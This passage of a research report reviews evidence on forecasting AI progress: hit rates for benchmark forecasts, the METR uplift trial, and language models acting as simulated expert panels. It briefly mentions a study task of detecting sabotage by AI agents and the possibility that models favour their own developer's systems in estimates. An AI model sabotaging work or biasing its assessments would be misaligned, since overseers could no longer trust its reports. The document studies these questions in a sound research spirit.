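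### Hit rates for seven forecasts about 2025

The AI Digest survey provides real hit rates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the answers of the survey's 421 respondents with what had happened by the end of 2025. Respondents could choose to add an 80% interval to each numerical forecast.

| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
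|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
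| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

About 77% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, so the group was overconfident by less than three percentage points. On the five benchmarks alone, the hit rate was 81%, much better than the 68% that Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found for experts in ecology and public health.

But the 906 intervals cover only seven outcomes, so one unusual result can change the overall hit rate a lot. If revenue had only tripled, the hit rate on that question would probably have been far higher, even though the forecasters would have been no more skilled.

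The people who gave intervals were also self-selected. Only 35% to 39% of those who answered each question supplied a valid interval, and people who volunteer one may have more practice with them. Epoch AI doesn't report the widths, so we don't know how informative the intervals were. The hit rate for OSWorld may be slightly out of date, since Epoch AI changed the outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication.

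The respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and were not a panel of leading specialists. Nearly three quarters reported some experience with AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected this by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate on the benchmarks.

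Some respondents' written reasons help explain the misses. On Cybench, many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. They were forecasting the companies' willingness to report scores as well as the models' ability, and the question didn't separate the two.

The organisers supplied a starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 instead of December. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, so everyone who multiplied the organisers' figure by an expected growth rate started from the same error. Epoch AI shows that this error only partly explains why the forecasts were too low. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion.

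The SWE-bench outcome shows how a fault in the test can make a good forecast miss. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, because earlier analyses had found errors in only 5% to 10% of the problems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved all the others would have scored around 84%, so the median forecast of 88% may have been out of reach for any model that hadn't seen the answers.

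### Forecasts that gave a whole distribution

Older contests asked for full probability distributions, from which an analyst can read off an interval at any confidence level. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform for professional forecasters. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. The combined forecast for MATH, a set of competition math problems, was 12.7%, and the best system scored 50.3%. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the forecast was 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%.

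Both results fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. The results for the other two benchmarks, which test computer vision, fell inside. On one of these, which measures how well a system copes with images altered to fool it, the result was 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%. Two out of four is a poor record for 90% intervals, but there are several reasons not to draw strong conclusions from it.

The MATH result appeared on the day the forecasts closed. Had it appeared a day later, the forecasts would have been scored against the previous best of about 7%. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution could be, which may have caused the miss on MMLU but probably not the one on MATH. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, said the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Another forecasting group, which could draw any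 distribution, had predicted the MATH score for 2026, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for the following year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result of 86.4% was at the 66th, so even a 50% interval would have contained both. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters, who had an extra month of information, captured the MATH result but were again far too low on MMLU. Two questions are too few to establish who is calibrated.

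He also looked at the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI specialists and superforecasters had predicted the same benchmarks for 2024. Since 2024 hadn't arrived, he compared their predictions with Metaculus's newer forecast instead of actual results. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU result would. For the AI specialists' 95th percentile, the chances were 15% and 30%. For a calibrated forecaster, the chance should be 5%. These figures suggest that the upper limits were too low, but they come from comparing forecasts with another forecast, so they aren't hit rates.

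In the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. The best score passed that level within a year, before the forecast period ended. The superforecasters hadn't taken account of a 50.3% result that was only days or weeks old, and they raised their forecasts in the next stage.

Steinhardt changed his mind about specialists. In 2022 he thought, based partly on informal conversations, that most machine learning researchers would do worse than the forecasters. A year later, the specialists in the tournament were ahead of the superforecasters. He suggests that specialists who agree to register forecasts may be better than average, and that people try harder when they have to write down a number and can win money. This is a modest argument for eliciting forecasts formally rather than asking colleagues informally.

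### Probabilities and single numbers

The tournament's organisers have since checked the forecasts for questions whose answers are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172 questions that 169 people answered in 2022, and gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

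| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives a chance of all four events happening of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, but this assumes the events are independent. All four depend on progress in language models, so one mistaken belief about the speed of that progress could explain all four underestimates. The table is strong evidence that both groups expected slower progress on these tests than occurred, but only weak evidence of how often their intervals would contain the true value across a variety of questions.

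By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Domain experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters didn't beat a formula that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend, although the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the formulas had an advantage, because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly.

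An organiser can calculate an interval from the past trend and score it alongside the panel's. If the experts' intervals don't score better than the trend-based ones on test questions, the panel's claim to special knowledge is weak, at least for quantities that have a trend.

More recent evidence is mostly single-number forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs LEAP, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). Its forecast for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, was 14%, and the actual score was 33%. Without the experts' intervals, we can't tell whether they had allowed for a score of 33% or thought it nearly impossible.

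*Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, members of the panel expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. This is a change of opinion that nobody can score for years. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes its author's January 2026 forecast of how long a software task AI systems would be able to complete half the time. By early March, that forecast already looked clearly too low.

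### When experts expected too much

By contrast, forecasters overestimated the benefit of AI in a trial by METR, the testing organisation that reviewed Anthropic's staff survey. In 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%. Economists predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval about 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

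This trial is especially relevant to panels on AI because it measured uplift rather than a benchmark score. It also shows that people who use a tool don't necessarily learn its effect. But it was one small trial with unusually experienced people working on familiar code, so all the forecasters' errors come from a single outcome. The forecasts are averages of best guesses, so they don't provide a hit rate for intervals.

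METR's follow-up in 2026, with newer tools, suggested a speed-up. METR didn't trust the size of the estimate, because some programmers would no longer take part if they had to work without AI, and others withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the measured effect is too small. A forecast of a moderate speed-up could have been wrong about early 2025 and right a year later, so a question about uplift has to specify the date and the tools.

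Forecasters may instead have underestimated uplift in biology. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025. The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. Based on the forecasters' written reasons, Epoch AI thinks they underestimated how much the models could help people with only basic training. But OpenAI was rating its own models, so the outcome is much weaker evidence about uplift than a trial would be.

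### What the errors have in common

People who forecast AI have often erred as a group, but not always in the same direction. Their forecasts were too low for most of the mathematics and knowledge benchmarks, hacking puzzles and revenue, but too high for resistance to altered images, public concern and the speed-up in METR's trial. An organiser therefore can't correct a panel by adding a fixed amount to every answer.

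Suppose a panel answers 20 test questions about benchmark scores, finds that it guessed too low on most of them, and raises its estimates of uplift in response. Before METR's trial, that would have moved the experts further from the truth. They could safely have learned from the test that their intervals were too narrow, but the direction of the error is useful only if the test questions and the main questions are about the same kind of quantity.

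Forecasters from different professions still made similar errors. Economists and machine learning experts have different training and mostly different employers, yet their predictions for METR's trial were within one percentage point of each other and both were wrong by nearly 60 points. Superforecasters and AI specialists both underestimated how well language models would do in mathematics. A shared incentive seems unlikely to explain the errors of groups this varied. They may have relied on the same public evidence, such as impressive demonstrations for METR's trial and slow past progress for mathematics, but nobody has tested this.

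In the tournament, the correlations between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. Forecasters' short-term accuracy therefore gives little reason to favour either the worried or the sceptical view of the distant future.

None of this evidence comes from the four-step question. The AI Digest survey fixed the confidence level at 80% and Carlini at 90%. Hypermind's forecasters gave whole distributions, and the main results from the tournament and METR's trial are probabilities and best guesses. The nine cybersecurity experts did answer the four-step question, but nobody can yet check their estimates of success rates and damage against the truth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by researchers, identifies the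 lack of resolved forecasts as a weakness of the whole field. For benchmark scores, an organiser could begin to fill this gap within a year by giving half of a group the four-step question and asking the other half for fixed 80% intervals.

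## Language models as panel members

Even a simple comparison of question formats needs people with time to answer dozens of questions, and few people know both AI and cybersecurity well. Murray and colleagues recruited nine experts for one ransomware scenario. Equally long forms for all nine scenarios would have required about 8,000 estimates from the panel over two rounds, so the team gave the other eight scenarios only to a language model, which played the part of several experts.

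Using language models as panel members is also much faster. According to *Scalable Delphi*, a three-round study with people typically takes three to four months. The paper's rerun of the ransomware questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took eleven minutes and cost about $11.

### How a simulated panel works

*Scalable Delphi* follows these steps:

1. The organiser writes a prompt containing the question, the evidence and a persona, which is a short description of an expert. The five cyber personas include a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.
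2. The model answers separately for each persona, without access to the other answers. It gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons.
3. Another copy of the model acts as mediator and summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to anyone.
4. Each simulated expert receives the summary and answers again.
5. A program combines the final answers, usually by taking their mean or median.

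Murray and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas. They prompted the model to break each benchmark task into steps, make a first estimate and work out what its interval implied before giving final numbers. They ran one round because in early experiments a second hadn't significantly changed the quality of the estimates.

### Tests with known answers

*Scalable Delphi* tests the first round of this procedure on public scores from Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym, a benchmark about exploiting known software flaws. Each time, the panel estimated one score after seeing all the others. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the mean of the other scores would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

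The correlations between estimates and true scores were also high, from 0.91 to 0.98. But on BountyBench, systems repaired 25% to 90% of the flaws and detected at most 12.5%, so knowing that detection is harder than repair is enough to produce a high correlation. Within one kind of task, the correlation averaged 0.71.

Memorised results probably don't explain the accuracy. When the models estimated Cybench scores without being given any of the others, the average errors rose to 19 points for GPT-5.1 and 13 for Opus 4.1. A more serious limitation is that most missing scores lay within the range of the scores supplied. On CyberGym, the estimates were furthest off when the missing system was better than all the others, which is the usual situation for a panel on future AI.

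### Agreement with people

On the five hacking puzzles from the Cybench pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5.0 points on average, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human groups differed by 16.6. But nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, so a model's estimates may be close to group A's because they contain the same errors.

Murray and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 with their nine experts on the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Some of this agreement may come from the baselines that both the experts and the model received. For quantities such as the number of criminal groups, the model's estimates were often lower than the experts', by as much as 70%. Because the analyst multiplies the factors, three quantities that are each 50% lower would make the total 87.5% lower.

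An organiser can't correct for this by raising every model's estimates, because Opus 4.1 gave higher numbers than people did. The table shows the median final estimates in *Scalable Delphi* for criminals with a model that can solve the hardest benchmark task:

| | Without AI | Nine people | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

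Multiplying the two rows gives about 8,400 attacks a year for GPT-5.1, 12,000 for the human experts and 158,000 for Opus 4.1. Both models' reasons included the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, so the reasons don't explain the difference.

The models' estimates of sea-level rise also differed from those of human specialists. For 2050 with high warming, both models put the ice sheets' contribution at about 65 millimetres, while the specialists' median was 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

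Another problem was that Sonnet 4.5's uncertainty followed no clear pattern as the hypothetical AI became more capable, whereas the human experts became less certain. In two of the scenarios without a human panel, the estimated harm was lower with current AI than with none. Murray and colleagues say this happened because the model predicted that AI tools would cause attackers some difficulties and because its intervals were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's.

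In the earlier example, the damage had a best guess of $1 million and fitted limits of $0.2 million and $8 million, which gave a mean of about $2 million. If a model keeps the best guess but its fitted limits are $0.5 million and $1.5 million, the mean falls to $1 million, so the change in limits alone halves the estimated damage.

### What a second round changes

The ransomware rerun shows how a summary can spread a misreading. According to the question sheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay hand over $550,000 on average. The human experts estimated the amount among victims who pay. In each model's panel, four of the five personas instead started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000.

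In the Opus panel, the remaining persona first estimated $575,000. After the mediator reported that one expert was notably higher than the rest, it lowered its estimate to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate downward." In the GPT-5.1 panel, the persona in the same position kept its estimate and pointed out that the others might be mixing two quantities. When the researchers reworded the question, every persona's first estimate for the weakest hypothetical AI was within 6% of $550,000.

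Across all the ransomware questions, two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 in the second. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points, then 4.4. The larger drop within a model makes sense because each panel received feedback only from copies of the same model. The tests with known answers used a single round, so they can't show whether the extra agreement improved accuracy.

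Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, did test this, with separate conditions for seeing other models' answers and discussing them. They showed small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 14 photographs of jars containing 38 to 589 disks and asked how many disks each jar held. In one condition, each model saw the other two models' numbers and answered again. In another, the three models exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree on a number.

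Seeing the numbers improved accuracy, and discussion improved it more. When the models answered separately again after the discussion, their typical error had fallen from a factor of about 3.0 to 2.5. However, discussion among three copies of the same model was no better than averaging their separate answers, so the gain didn't come just from generating more text.

Mixed groups also did better after discussion when they judged conference papers, looked for sabotage by AI agents and forecast World Cup results. But the best single model beat the mixed group on the jars, the papers and the World Cup forecasts. Google's model was best on two of these tasks and Anthropic's on the third, so an organiser would need test questions similar to the real ones to know which model to use.

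These results don't show that discussion would help a panel on uplift. The models were small, gave no intervals, and were told to reach agreement, which IDEA doesn't require. Having them answer a second time in private also did little to prevent conformity. On the sabotage task, 417 of 447 second ratings exactly matched the number the group had agreed on.

### Stated confidence and hit rate

Language models' intervals are too narrow, as people's usually are. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used estimation questions, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tested newer and larger models on numerical forecasts and let them search for information.

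| Test | Model | Stated confidence | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation questions | GPT-4o mini | 90% | 63% |
| Estimation questions | GPT-4o mini | 95% | 59% |
| Estimation questions | GPT-4o mini | 99% | 64% |
| Numerical forecasts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 79.1% |
| Numerical forecasts | Grok 4 | 90% | 76.4% |
| Numerical forecasts | GPT-5.4 | 90% | 75.3% |

The last three rows are the best results in *QuantSightBench*. They suggest that larger models may be less overconfident, but the questions differ too much for a direct comparison. Asking GPT-4o mini for more confidence hardly changed its hit rate, which is a separate problem. In *Scalable Delphi*, the panels' plausible ranges contained the true score between 39% and 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Those ranges had no stated confidence level, so we can't calculate how overconfident they were.

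In other tests, models state how sure they are of an answer instead of giving an interval. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that the most accurate wasn't the best calibrated. Good answers alone are therefore not enough reason for an organiser to choose a model for its intervals.

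Epstein and colleagues corrected the hit rate with conformal prediction. They took questions with known answers and measured how far each true value lay beyond the interval's nearest limit, counting the distance as negative if the value was inside. They then widened every new interval by one of the larger distances. With 19 such questions and a target of 90%, they would sort the distances from smallest to largest and use the 18th. This brought hit rates close to the target.

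The correction is reliable only if the new questions are like the test questions, so an organiser could use it for next month's benchmark scores but not for the number of criminal groups.

### Five personas are not five experts

Personas run on the same model share its training, so they probably share most of its errors. Five personas whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 provide about as much information as 1.1 independent ones, by the formula for correlated experts. Replacing the five cyber personas with five identical "superforecasters" changed the average estimates on the Cybench pilot's questions by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1.

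Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to get more variety by using 50 simulated experts and making the model's output more random. But more randomness doesn't remove errors that come from training. The researchers ran up to five rounds and gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers changed least, which also favors an expert that repeats the same mistake.

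The probabilities were meant for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. One claim might be that a developer would take its model offline within a day if the model proved unsafe. On 100 resolved questions from Metaculus, the simulated panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, but good calibration alone doesn't show that the panel's forecasts were informative.

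The panels in *Scalable Delphi* were typically wrong by about five points even on benchmark scores, and a safety case needs much more precision than that. Barrett and colleagues calculated that an argument with seven independent parts needs 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. At 98% each, just 1.3 points lower, overall confidence is only 87%.

### Estimating the abilities of other models

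A language model asked about AI may be assessing its developer's products or a system much like itself. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues based their definition of current AI partly on Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score, then used Sonnet 4.5 to estimate how much such an AI would help criminals. Its low estimates for quantities aren't evidence of favouritism, because the true values are unknown and Opus 4.1, from the same developer, gave high estimates. The two models also received different prompts.

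A model may also have biases other than favouritism. It may underestimate its own generation because its training data mostly describes older models. Its developer may also have trained it to describe its abilities cautiously or favourably.

The BountyBench data in *Scalable Delphi* could be used to check whether models favour their own developer's systems when estimating benchmark scores. Of the ten systems, four used OpenAI models and two used Anthropic models. The paper reports accuracy across all ten together, but an analyst could compare how much GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 each overestimated the two developers' systems. If both models overestimate Anthropic's systems equally, the developer's name or reputation may be misleading them. If only Opus does so, favouritism is a more plausible explanation, though six systems are too few to settle it.

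Hiding the names would remove one source of favouritism, but also most of the useful information. When the systems and the benchmark were anonymous, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. Organisers should therefore use models from several developers and report their answers separately. This still wouldn't reveal a bias about AI that all language models share.

### Where a simulated panel can help

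The best-supported use of language models is to test a questionnaire before any human expert sees it. The ransom misreading appeared in the models' first answers, and an organiser who had run the models beforehand could have fixed the wording for about $11. If the models' answers reflect different readings of a question, people may read it differently too, but agreement among the models doesn't show that the wording is clear.

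A simulated panel can also help an organiser decide which questions the experts should spend time on. In Barrett and colleagues' test, wider disagreement tended to go with wrong answers, although the evidence was weak (*p* = 0.053). *Scalable Delphi* recommends looking at the first-round spread and the differences between models, because the second round hides disagreement. On the ransomware form, this would have drawn attention to the number of criminal groups. The organiser can also remove a piece of evidence and rerun the questions to see which estimates depend on it.

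Human experts should give their first estimates before seeing any from a model, so that the model's estimates don't anchor theirs. The model's reasons can then go into the discussion, labelled as coming from a model. The organiser shouldn't count model personas as extra panel members or average their numbers with the experts'.

If only a few experts are available for many scenarios, it would be better to give them a random sample of questions from every scenario than all the questions from one. Murray and colleagues' comparison covers ransomware against small companies, and close agreement there is little evidence of close agreement on espionage by the most capable state hackers.
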